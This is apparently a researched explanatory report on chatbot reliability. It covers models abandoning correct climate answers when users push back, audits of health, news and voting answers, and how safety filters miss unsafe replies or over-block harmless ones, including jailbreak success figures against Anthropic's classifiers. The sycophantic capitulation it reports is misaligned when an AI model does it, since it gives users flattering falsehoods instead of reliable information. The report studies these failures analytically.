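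UNESCO attributes the pattern to training that rewards agreement with the user. Leona Verdadero, the UNESCO report's lead author, calls it a "design flaw" in Kitson (2026), *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*. Preference training could easily produce it. If raters tend to prefer replies that accept their corrections, and don't always check whether the corrections were right, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly.

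A chatbot should be somewhat willing to reconsider when a user objects, because the objection is evidence that its answer may be wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and users object to 5% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they will object to 45 correct ones and 50 wrong ones, so slightly more than half of the objections are justified. On a question where the chatbot is right 99.9% of the time, only about 1% of the same users' objections would be justified. A good chatbot would check its answer in the first case and politely keep it in the second, which clearly includes questions about the role of carbon dioxide.

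Tests on other subjects suggest that models often fail to make this distinction. TELUS Digital, a technology services company, challenged four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions with prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong". CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds* reports that the challenges didn't reliably improve the answers, though Gemini 3 Pro was steadier than GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-4. The University of Arizona's *Study* describes an earlier study of seven models, all of which were easier to mislead on obscure topics. The lack of training text that causes false answers about rare facts may therefore also make models easier to talk out of correct answers. But four of the seven also corrected all their errors when given a second chance, so training a model never to back down would also prevent such corrections.

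It is hard to tell from the UNESCO report how a particular chatbot would behave, because the report names only two of the 15 models in this experiment and gives no separate results for them, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. Illingworth tried a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with three false claims and three kinds of pressure, 27 conversations in all. Only ChatGPT gave in, when Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot are too few to rank them, but the results suggest that some current products resist pressure better than the report's averages imply.

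### Audits of health answers

Auditors ask chatbots a fixed set of questions and have people check the answers. One of the most widely reported audits appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. For it, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025, for a total of 250 answers. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

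According to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' answers to health questions and found 49.6% problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer.

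The chatbots described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* refused to answer only two of 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The answers generally sounded certain and contained few caveats.

The researchers designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation, so the 49.6% is not an estimate of how often chatbots mislead people about health, and they acknowledge that this design may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers, and questions with a fixed set of possible answers produced the rest. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include something bad. The raters also considered completeness and false balance, so a problematic answer did not have to contain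 a false statement. All five chatbots have since received newer models.

A more recent audit on a narrow topic found fewer problems. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight of them (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none contained potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the eight, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. But each chatbot gave only 11 answers, and a chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong would still have about a 9% chance of making no errors in 11.

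### Audits of news and public information

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem of any kind in 45% of the answers, which is the most quoted figure. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%, and major problems with accuracy affected 20%.

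Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For 14 days in February 2026, they tested six chatbots on 2,100 factual questions drawn from BBC reports published the same day. A model can't have learned such facts in training, so the test measures its ability to find and use new information rather than its memory. The test also avoids most arguments over context and tone, but it leaves out the attribution problems that the broadcasters often found.

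For the first report of its 2026 benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact studied how chatbots' answers change over time. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and fairness on civic questions.

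Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about some of the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot can make this last error even when it is drawing on an accurate government page.

The daily repeats are valuable because asking each question only once may produce an unusually good or bad answer. Inconsistent answers, such as DeepSeek's three dates for one birthday, can also be a sign of guessing, but they don't prove it, since search results and government policies change from day to day. With only 22 questions, the benchmark is a better measure of how stable answers are than of how accurate chatbots are in general.

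### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 American midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the results, which NPR reported. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

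Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven tools answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the real deadline.

OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. According to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on Claude's website. If so, the interface can't explain much of Claude's error rate, although Anthropic's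 objection is reasonable in principle because a finished app may include instructions or tools that the developer interface lacks.

Other reviews of voting information reached quite different figures in the same season. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study that found nearly a third of answers incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time.

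### Why the error rates can't be compared

These figures don't show that chatbots are worse at health than at voting, or that they improved between September and October.

| Subject | Answers that counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Health topics prone to misinformation | Could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 49.6% |
| Wrist injury | At least one inaccurate or misleading statement | 18.2% |
| News | At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
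| News | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Voting, September | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Voting, October | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Voting, October | Wrong in a way that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Voter guides | Basic information wrong | Up to 48% |

The definitions alone can explain large differences. An answer that gives the correct registration deadline but omits the exceptions could count as incomplete in one study and correct in another. The figure for voter guides is also a maximum, while the 13.9% is an average over seven tools, including one that was wrong a third of the time.

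Longer answers also fail more often when a single mistake counts as a failure. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then contains an error about 10% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 33% of the time. A detailed voter guide could easily do worse than a one-sentence reply from the same chatbot, even if each claim is equally likely to be right.

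The choice of questions matters at least as much. The *BMJ Open* researchers chose questions meant to expose weaknesses, while Dewey Square Group used questions from real voters. Language can change the results too. In the UNESCO report, average accuracy across five models was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili.

Chatbots can also change during an audit. In another study of voting questions, the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI changed the format of its answers partway through. The health audit's results were 14 months old when they were published, so they are good evidence that the chatbots of early 2025 gave poor answers to difficult health questions, but weak evidence about current chatbots.

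Chatbots score highest on benchmarks with short questions and settled answers. On textbook climate science they score 88–96%, which still means getting between one in 25 and one in eight questions wrong. The October voting result was similar, but the similarity means little because the two tests differ in nearly every respect described above.

High scores on such benchmarks also don't carry over to harder questions on the same subject. The climate researchers asked models 656 questions about whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, and checked the answers against a climate simulator. The models averaged 33.8% correct, while random guessing would average 33.3%. A user who has just received several correct answers about the greenhouse effect has little reason to suspect that the next answer, about combining a carbon tax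 with a subsidy, may be no better than a guess.

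## How do unsafe replies get past the filter?

Filters miss some unsafe replies because they are unsafe only in the context of the message they answer, and others because they come up in conversations unlike those in the filter's training data. Developers can reduce the misses by lowering the threshold for blocking a reply, but the filter then blocks many more harmless replies.

### Replies that are harmless on their own

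A reply can get past the filter when it is unsafe only because of the message it answers. The preface to *Proceedings of Safety4ConvAI* (2024), from a workshop on chatbot safety, gives the example of "Yes I agree", which is harmless by itself but unsafe as a reply to something hateful. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The same words would be a kind reply to someone thinking of learning the piano. A classifier that processes only the reply gives both the same score, so no threshold can block one and pass the other.

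The obvious remedy is to give the classifier the earlier conversation as well. Dinan and colleagues tested this on small talk that crowdworkers had continued with offensive messages. With the earlier turns, their best classifier's F1 for offensive messages rose from 59.0 to 66.4, but it rose only to 60.5 when the input didn't mark where the new message began. The score of a much simpler classifier, which averages all the words it receives, fell from 37.1 to 23.6 with the earlier turns, probably because the few words that mattered became a smaller part of the average.

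Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built a test set of about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply, mostly from Reddit. Annotators first checked each reply alone, and the researchers kept only those that seemed safe. About 45% of these replies were unsafe as responses to their messages. The unsafe replies fall into five groups: veiled insults to the user, replies that ignore signs of danger to the user, medical advice from a general chatbot, agreement with something toxic, and biased remarks about a group.

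The table gives F1 for the unsafe replies. Detoxify and Perspective API are free tools for detecting toxic text.

| Classifier | Reply only | Reply and message |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.9 | 56.9 |
| Perspective API | 11.5 | 57.7 |
| Classifier trained on provoked chatbot conversations | – | 61.8 |
| Classifier trained on this kind of case | – | 84.7 |

The scores of about 10 partly reflect the study's design, since the researchers had removed every reply that looked unsafe on its own. The scores in the second column are less impressive than they look, because random labels would score 48.1. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the free tools' improvement to toxic words in the user's message. A tool that reacts to those words will flag a reply that objects to a racist remark as well as one that agrees with it.

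The third classifier comes from the 2021 study by Xu and colleagues that BlenderBot 3's developers followed. Like BlenderBot 3's filter, it processes the earlier conversation, but it did only slightly better than the free tools. Sun and colleagues suggest that most unsafe replies in its training data contained offensive wording, so the classifier could identify most of them without using the context. Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they trained the classifier on single messages instead of whole conversations, its F1 on provoked conversations fell only from 80.8 to 78.3.

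The user's message matters more for detecting some kinds of harm than others. In a finer-grained test, Sun and colleagues' classifiers identified medical advice almost as well without the message (90.9) as with it (94.5), since the reply usually names the drugs and treatments. Without the message, the score fell from 85.2 to 63.0 for veiled insults and from 77.2 to 59.2 for ignored danger. Medical advice should be one of the easier cases for a classifier trained to find it. BlenderBot 3's general classifier was trained mainly on offensive language, which may be why the conversation about kidney transplants got past it.

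Some unsafe replies get past the filter because the classifier learned from wrong labels. The annotators agreed least about replies that ignore danger, with a kappa of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the kinds of harm labeled by hand, the researchers used the answer chosen by at least two of three annotators. Suppose 10% of people would recognize a remark as an insult to their group. At least two of three randomly chosen annotators would recognize it only about 3% of the time, so the classifier would nearly always learn that the remark is safe. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their consensus labels may miss offense to underrepresented groups in the same way.

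The test by Sun and colleagues covers only one message and one reply, but in a longer conversation the sign of danger may be many turns back. OpenAI tests its models separately on severe cases where the risk comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, and reports that GPT-6 Astra handles them better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Paid workers' conversations and the public's

BlenderBot 3's filter was originally trained on Wikipedia comments and on messages that paid workers wrote or provoked. Xu and colleagues tested the filter's classifier on labeled messages from several months of public conversations with the chatbot. They then added such messages to the training data, retrained the classifier and tested it again. The scores are F1 for unsafe messages.

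| Test data | Deployed classifier | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversations with BlenderBot 3 | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Conversations in which paid workers provoked a bot | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Messages written to slip past a classifier | 86.2 | 78.7 |
| Offensive messages written without that aim | 93.6 | 93.8 |

A developer who looked only at the older tests would have expected an F1 of at least 80 in public use. The researchers conclude that a filter's training data has to come from the same kind of conversation the filter will screen.

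The first row exaggerates the difference, however, as Xu and colleagues point out. The filter was running when the public used the chatbot, so it had already missed any unsafe reply that reached a user. Suppose a model produces 100 unsafe replies and its filter blocks 90. If researchers later run the same filter on the ten that reached users, it will miss all ten, and they will measure a recall of 0% for a filter that caught 90%. BlenderBot 3's classifier scored well above zero, probably because the labeled messages included those from users, which stay in the log whether or not the filter flags them.

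To measure a filter's true recall, researchers would have to label a sample of everything the model generated, including the replies the filter blocked.

Earlier work by Dinan and colleagues shows the effect of unfamiliar data without this distortion. Their first classifier, trained only on Wikipedia comments, scored 83.3 on other Wikipedia comments. It scored 68.1 on a test whose offensive messages came from crowdworkers who were not trying to get past any classifier. About one message in ten was offensive in both tests, so that proportion doesn't explain the drop. Training on such crowdworker messages raised the score to 88.0. The first classifier scored 0 on messages that crowdworkers had written to get past it, because the researchers had kept only the messages it missed. BlenderBot 3's 51.4 probably reflects both effects, but the published figures don't separate them.

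The 98.4 also warrants some caution because people often disagree about which messages are inappropriate, as the comparison of users' complaints with raters' verdicts showed. Such disagreement normally limits how closely a classifier can match the labels, so a nearly perfect score suggests that the test messages were unusually clear or closely resembled the training messages.

Paid workers' conversations differ from the public's for several reasons. The harmless examples that Dinan and colleagues used came from paid workers getting to know each other and discussing their interests. BlenderBot 3's users often turned to divisive politics and to Meta itself, and a classifier trained on few harmless messages about politics has little basis for telling them from offensive ones. Paid workers also follow instructions, and when Xu and colleagues changed those instructions in their 2021 study, the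 share of unsafe messages changed for both the workers and the bots. Members of the public have no instructions, and their topics change with the news.

A developer therefore has to retrain a filter repeatedly, and each round can make it worse at something else. In Xu and colleagues' tests, safety was unaffected on three of the four public datasets, but the score fell by 7.5 points on the fourth, which contains messages written to slip past a classifier. They nevertheless write that safety on the public datasets was unaffected.

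### Misses in friendly conversations

Raters judged 0.59% of BlenderBot 3's messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. All of these inappropriate messages had passed the filter. In the adversarial conversations, the classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages.

Hostile users make misses more likely, but more than a third of the misses happened in standard conversations, which were far more common. The bot sent about 1.96 million messages in standard conversations and 0.8 million in adversarial ones. At the rates the raters found, about 11,600 of the standard messages and 19,200 of the adversarial ones were inappropriate.

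This share is approximate. The rates come from only about 6,000 rated bot messages, of which a few dozen were inappropriate. The classifier that missed these replies also sorted the conversations, so any hostile conversation it failed to recognize would count as standard, and some of the 11,600 may belong in the other group.

### What happens over a million replies

Even a good filter makes many mistakes when it checks enough replies. Suppose a chatbot generates one million replies, of which 0.5% are unsafe. The filter catches 95% of the unsafe replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones.

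- Of the 5,000 unsafe replies, the filter blocks 4,750 and lets 250 through.
- Of the 995,000 harmless replies, it blocks 9,950.
- It blocks 14,700 replies in total, and about two thirds of them (68%) are harmless.

The filter reduces the share of unsafe replies that users see from one in 200 to about one in 3,900. But a user whose reply is blocked has most likely asked for nothing wrong, and in that case the block is an evasive answer. The same filter setting produces both the 250 misses and the 9,950 false alarms.

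The developer can change the balance by moving the threshold. The next table compares three settings for the same million replies. The rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Unsafe replies caught | Harmless replies blocked | Misses | False alarms | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 995 | 20% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 250 | 9,950 | 68% |
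| Low | 99% | 5% | 50 | 49,750 | 91% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the number of false alarms added per miss prevented rises. Going from the high threshold to the medium one prevents 750 misses and adds 8,955 false alarms, or about 12 for each miss prevented. Going from medium to low prevents only 200 more misses and adds 39,800 false alarms, or 199 for each. Accepting 199 false alarms to prevent one miss would not be worthwhile for mildly rude remarks, but it could be for replies that encourage suicide. A developer can therefore reasonably use separate classifiers with different thresholds for different harms.

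As the model improves, false alarms make up a larger share of what the filter blocks. If training reduces unsafe replies from 0.5% to 0.05% and the medium filter keeps the same error rates, only 25 unsafe replies get through, but the filter still blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, which make up 95% of its blocks. Its recall might also fall, since the unsafe replies that a well-trained model still produces are probably less obvious.

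This arithmetic treats all harmless replies alike, but false alarms affect some people more than others. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, warns that safety classifiers are often too quick to flag content about marginalized groups. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies overall, the rate could be several times higher for someone asking about their own religion or sexuality, and a developer who checks only the average wouldn't notice.

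### Published figures for current filters

Anthropic has published the most complete figures, for filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. These filters are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the figures don't measure how well a filter catches insults or bad advice on self-harm. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

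| | First version (2025) | Second version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in tests with deliberate attacks | 4.4% of attacks succeeded, against 86% without the filter | One serious gap in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The first figure for misses is the share of attacks that worked, and the second is how often testers discovered a serious gap, so the ratio between them doesn't measure how much the filter improved. Determined testers still find gaps in filters, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that some will remain.

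The 87% drop in false alarms that Anthropic reports, from 0.38 to 0.05, has an uncertain starting point. In its 2025 account of the first version, Anthropic noted that the rise in refusals on real traffic was not statistically significant. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the second version, it is the share of all requests that the system refused. Some of those refusals may have been justified, so the filter blocked at most 0.05% of traffic by mistake, or 500 requests in a million, compared with 9,950 in the example above.

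A refusal rate this low would normally require a high threshold, which would miss many unsafe replies. The second version avoids some of this trade-off by checking in two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the chatbot's network has already computed, so it needs little extra compute and can run on every exchange. It passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier for a closer check. Of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would end in a refusal, so the second stage clears about 99% of what the first one flags. The first stage can therefore have a low threshold without annoying users, although the second stage can't catch anything the first one lets through.

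The larger classifier also checks the user's message and the reply together, while the first version checked them separately. In Anthropic's tests, this change alone cut successful attacks by more than half, a much larger gain from context than Dinan and colleagues found in 2019. It also required 50% more computing than the earlier filter, so the company added the first stage, which uses little computing. The complete system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the first version needed.

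None of these figures measures how often a filter misses unsafe replies in ordinary traffic. To estimate that, researchers would have to label a very large random sample of the exchanges that the filter passed. If one in 100,000 of those exchanges is unsafe, they would need to label about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one unsafe exchange. Developers can measure false alarms far more easily, because they only have to examine the few exchanges that the filter blocked.

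Trigger rates also vary a great deal between filters from the same company. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing that fewer than 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to a weaker model. If the figure were 5%, and each session contained 20 requests with the same independent chance of triggering the filter, about 0.26% of requests would trigger it, five times the rate for Sonnet 4.5. The true ratio could be quite different, since triggers probably cluster in sessions about biology or computer security.

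Most of the difference is probably deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin against cybersecurity misuse than any earlier model, and so accepted more false alarms. A classifier the company added in June 2026 misses less than 1% of the specific behavior it targets, but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reduced false alarms below their level at Fable 5's launch, though the filter was still more likely to trigger than the one on Claude Opus 5.

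## Could a filter catch falsehood, vagueness and evasion?

A filter can catch some false, vague and evasive replies, but filtering alone can't remove these failures. A false sentence can look just like a true one, so the filter needs knowledge that the model lacked or failed to use. Whether a reply is vague or evasive depends partly on what the model could have said instead. A filter can only choose among the replies the model generates, so if none is right, it can at best show a fallback.

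### What the filter would need to know

Offensive text often contains offensive words, so a classifier can learn to recognize much of it from examples. But no such words show whether "The Thunderbolt closed in 1982" or "The Thunderbolt closed in 1992" is true. The classifier must have learned the date or be able to look it up, and a developer who has that information could also give it to the chatbot. A separate check is still useful when the chatbot has the right information and misuses it. BlenderBot 3 had a passage about the ride being gone, and comparing its reply with that passage could have caught the mistake.

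A filter needs at least the user's question to recognize evasion. In 2026, SemEval, an annual competition for language-processing systems, included a task on evasive answers by politicians. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper on one entry, lists the categories. An answer is "general" if it lacks the requested specificity, a "deflection" if it starts on topic and then makes a different point, and "dodging" if it ignores the question. A classifier that processes only the answer can't apply these definitions, because all three compare the answer with the question.

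People often disagree about whether an answer is evasive, even when they can see the question. The competition used 3,756 question-and-answer pairs from White House interviews. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes another entry, reports that annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect) when sorting answers into clear replies, clear non-replies and ambivalent ones, and 0.48 when using nine finer categories. A filter trained on such labels would learn from many debatable ones.

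The labels also don't show whether the speaker could have given a better answer. One of the nine categories is claiming ignorance, which is honest if the speaker doesn't know and evasive otherwise. Similarly, a chatbot's vague answer may or may not be the best it could give. A system could use the follow-up questions described earlier to find out, but that would go beyond checking a finished reply.

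### How much can selection achieve?

Suppose a chatbot answers the same question many times, and a fraction p of its answers is right. A checker accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. The share of all answers that are right and accepted is pa, and the share that are wrong and accepted is (1 − p)b. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

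Suppose p is 0.1, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are right, and the checker accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 180 of the 900 wrong ones. So 90 of the 270 accepted answers, or one third, are right. This is a large improvement on the original 10%, but most of the accepted answers are still wrong. If p is 0, the user gets either a wrong answer or the fallback reply, however good the checker is.

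A developer might try to do better by generating more answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that generates N answers and shows a random one of those that the checker accepts. The probability that the user gets a right answer is

(pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the share of answers that the checker accepts, here 0.27. The first factor is the probability that an accepted answer is right, and the second is the probability that the checker accepts at least one. With the same numbers as before, the results are as follows.

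| Answers generated | At least one is right | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | User gets the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 67% | 0.2% |

Allowing more attempts mostly replaces the fallback with wrong answers. With 20 attempts, the model usually generates at least one right answer, but the user sees a right answer only a third of the time. If a wrong answer did as much harm as a right one did good, the developer would do best to show the fallback every time.

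Programming tests show the same effect. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a small set of tests, then used a much larger set to check which programs worked. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the small set but failed the large one. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers applied a penalty for each faulty program that passed the small set, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for a weak model with a high penalty it could be zero.

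The exception is a checker that never accepts a wrong answer (b = 0), because further attempts can then only help. Software that checks formal mathematical proofs comes close to this, but no such checker exists for everyday questions about history or health.

The formula treats one question at a time, but questions differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have included a right solution 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, it solved 98% of the problems at least once. But choosing the most common answer to each problem, a popular method that needs no separate checker, never got much more than 43% right.

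Adding more checks can even make the selection worse. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Suppose, in the example above, 30% of the wrong answers are plausible enough to pass 60% of checks, while the others pass about 3%. A single check accepts about 20% of wrong answers, as before. A majority vote over a very large number of checks accepts all the plausible wrong answers and rejects the other wrong ones, so b rises to 30%. If each right answer passes 90% of checks, the vote also raises a to 100%. The probability that an accepted answer is right falls from 33% to 27%.

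Voting lowers this probability whenever it increases b by a larger factor than a. Iyengar found that this happened with the judges on the mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### A theorem about detecting falsehoods

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that a program with unlimited computing power cannot, in general, detect false output if it learns only from true statements. They also prove that such a program can always do so if it is also given false statements labeled as false.

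This setup has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and the detector isn't told which world is real. An adversary gives it the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, but must eventually give it every one. At each step, the detector can check whether a statement is true in a given world and whether the language model can generate it. It then gives a verdict on whether the model ever generates a falsehood. The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, its verdict is correct and stays correct.

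Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when some program could eventually identify, from the true statements, which world in a collection of possible worlds is the real one. Researchers have studied this identification problem since the 1960s, and it can be solved only for a very limited range of collections.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A hotel has rooms numbered from 1, either finitely or infinitely many. The true statements are "There is a room 1", "There is a room 2" and so on, one for each room. A chatbot can generate such a statement for every number, so it generates no falsehoods only if the hotel is infinite. The adversary repeats "There is a room 1" until the detector flags the chatbot for generating falsehoods. The detector must eventually do this, because it also has to succeed if the hotel has only one room. The adversary then reveals room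 2, repeats that statement until the detector flags the chatbot again, and continues in the same way. Every room eventually appears, so the hotel is infinite and the chatbot generates no falsehoods, but the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times.

(The paper's own example of an impossible case is a collection in which each world consists of the multiples of some number. This seems to be a mistake, since the smallest number the detector receives eventually identifies the world.)

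In the version with labeled errors, the detector eventually receives every statement, correctly labeled true or false. It only has to check whether the chatbot can generate any statement labeled false. If the hotel has 50 rooms, "There is a room 51" will at some point arrive labeled false, and the detector can then correctly conclude that the chatbot generates falsehoods.

Both results depend on several assumptions:

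- The possible worlds form a countable collection, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Every statement is clearly true or clearly false in each world.
- The examples contain no mistakes.
- The language model generates statements without a prompt.
- The detector has unlimited computing time and only needs to be right eventually.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, because detection in practice should be even harder. The same simplifications weaken the positive result, because the detector eventually gets a complete answer key, which no developer has, and the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. The researchers leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and whether it could handle wrong labels.

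Another limit of the negative result is that it concerns whether a model ever generates a falsehood, while a filter has to judge a single reply. In the same setup, a filter could block each statement until it appeared among the true examples, and it would eventually classify any particular statement correctly. This filter would be useless in practice because it would block every true statement not yet among the examples, but it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out filters for false replies. The theorem better supports the narrower claim that developers should train detectors on labeled errors as well as on true text.

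### Filters that score quality

*LaMDA* describes a filter that selects the best of several replies as well as blocking unsafe ones. Google's model generated several candidates, estimated how raters would judge each of them, and discarded those that were too likely to be unsafe. It then ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the estimated probability that raters would give the reply that label. The same network generated and scored the replies. Since it had already processed the conversation and the candidate, each score required only a few more tokens.

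The next table applies the formula to four replies to a user who asks which games are available on Oculus. The probabilities and the game Moon Harvest are invented.

| Candidate reply | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love virtual reality, do you?" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| "There are lots of great ones for every taste." | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| "Beat Saber, where you slice blocks to music." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 4.35 |
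| "Moon Harvest, where you run a farm on the moon." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 4.35 |

Ranking works well against the evasive and vague replies here because the model also generated more specific ones. The false reply ties with the true one because the formula has no term for truth. If the model had generated only the first two candidates, the vague reply would have ranked first.

Google checked facts in a separate step. In one conversation, the model's draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had influenced the painter Miró, although his career was largely over by the time of her first solo exhibitions in the 1970s. The model searched for both names, found no support for the claim and replaced it with a fact from a museum's website. This step goes beyond filtering because it produces a reply that wasn't among the candidates. With it, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that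 made claims about the world, while raters found 92.3% of replies sensible. The developers point out that a reply can match its source and still be false.

Meta's reward model for BlenderBot 3x, the version retrained on public conversations, could serve as a similar filter. Xu and colleagues trained several versions of the model to predict whether people would rate a message good or bad. A version trained only on users' thumbs up and down agreed with paid raters on 80.7% of test messages. One trained on the raters' labels reached 88.8%, and adding feedback from the more reliable users raised this to 89.2%. Adding safety datasets reduced agreement slightly, to 87.5%, but the model then correctly classified 98.2% of messages as safe or unsafe, up from 87.6%.

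The test included only messages on which all three raters agreed, so the reward model would probably do worse on the rest. Raters called about 69% of all labeled messages good, so a program that called every message good would have been right about that often.

Still, a filter with 89.2% accuracy could remove many bad messages. Paid raters judged 16.9% of BlenderBot 3's public messages bad. If the filter were equally accurate on good and bad messages, it would block about 151 of the 169 bad messages in every 1,000, and only 2.4% of the messages that passed would be bad. It would also block about 90 good messages, and users would get a fallback in place of nearly a quarter of all messages. Generating another message would often be better than using a fallback, if the model could produce a good one.

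Meta used the reward model to label training examples rather than to block replies. As a filter, it would probably have caught many replies that were incoherent or ignored the user's last message. It would have been less reliable against plausible falsehoods, because raters who don't notice an error will label the reply good.

### Detectors for false statements

Researchers have also built detectors specifically for factual errors. The method that needs the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four open models, and found that stated confidence was generally less useful than comparing several answers to the same question.

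Semantic entropy, a well-known method of this kind, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

−Σ p log p

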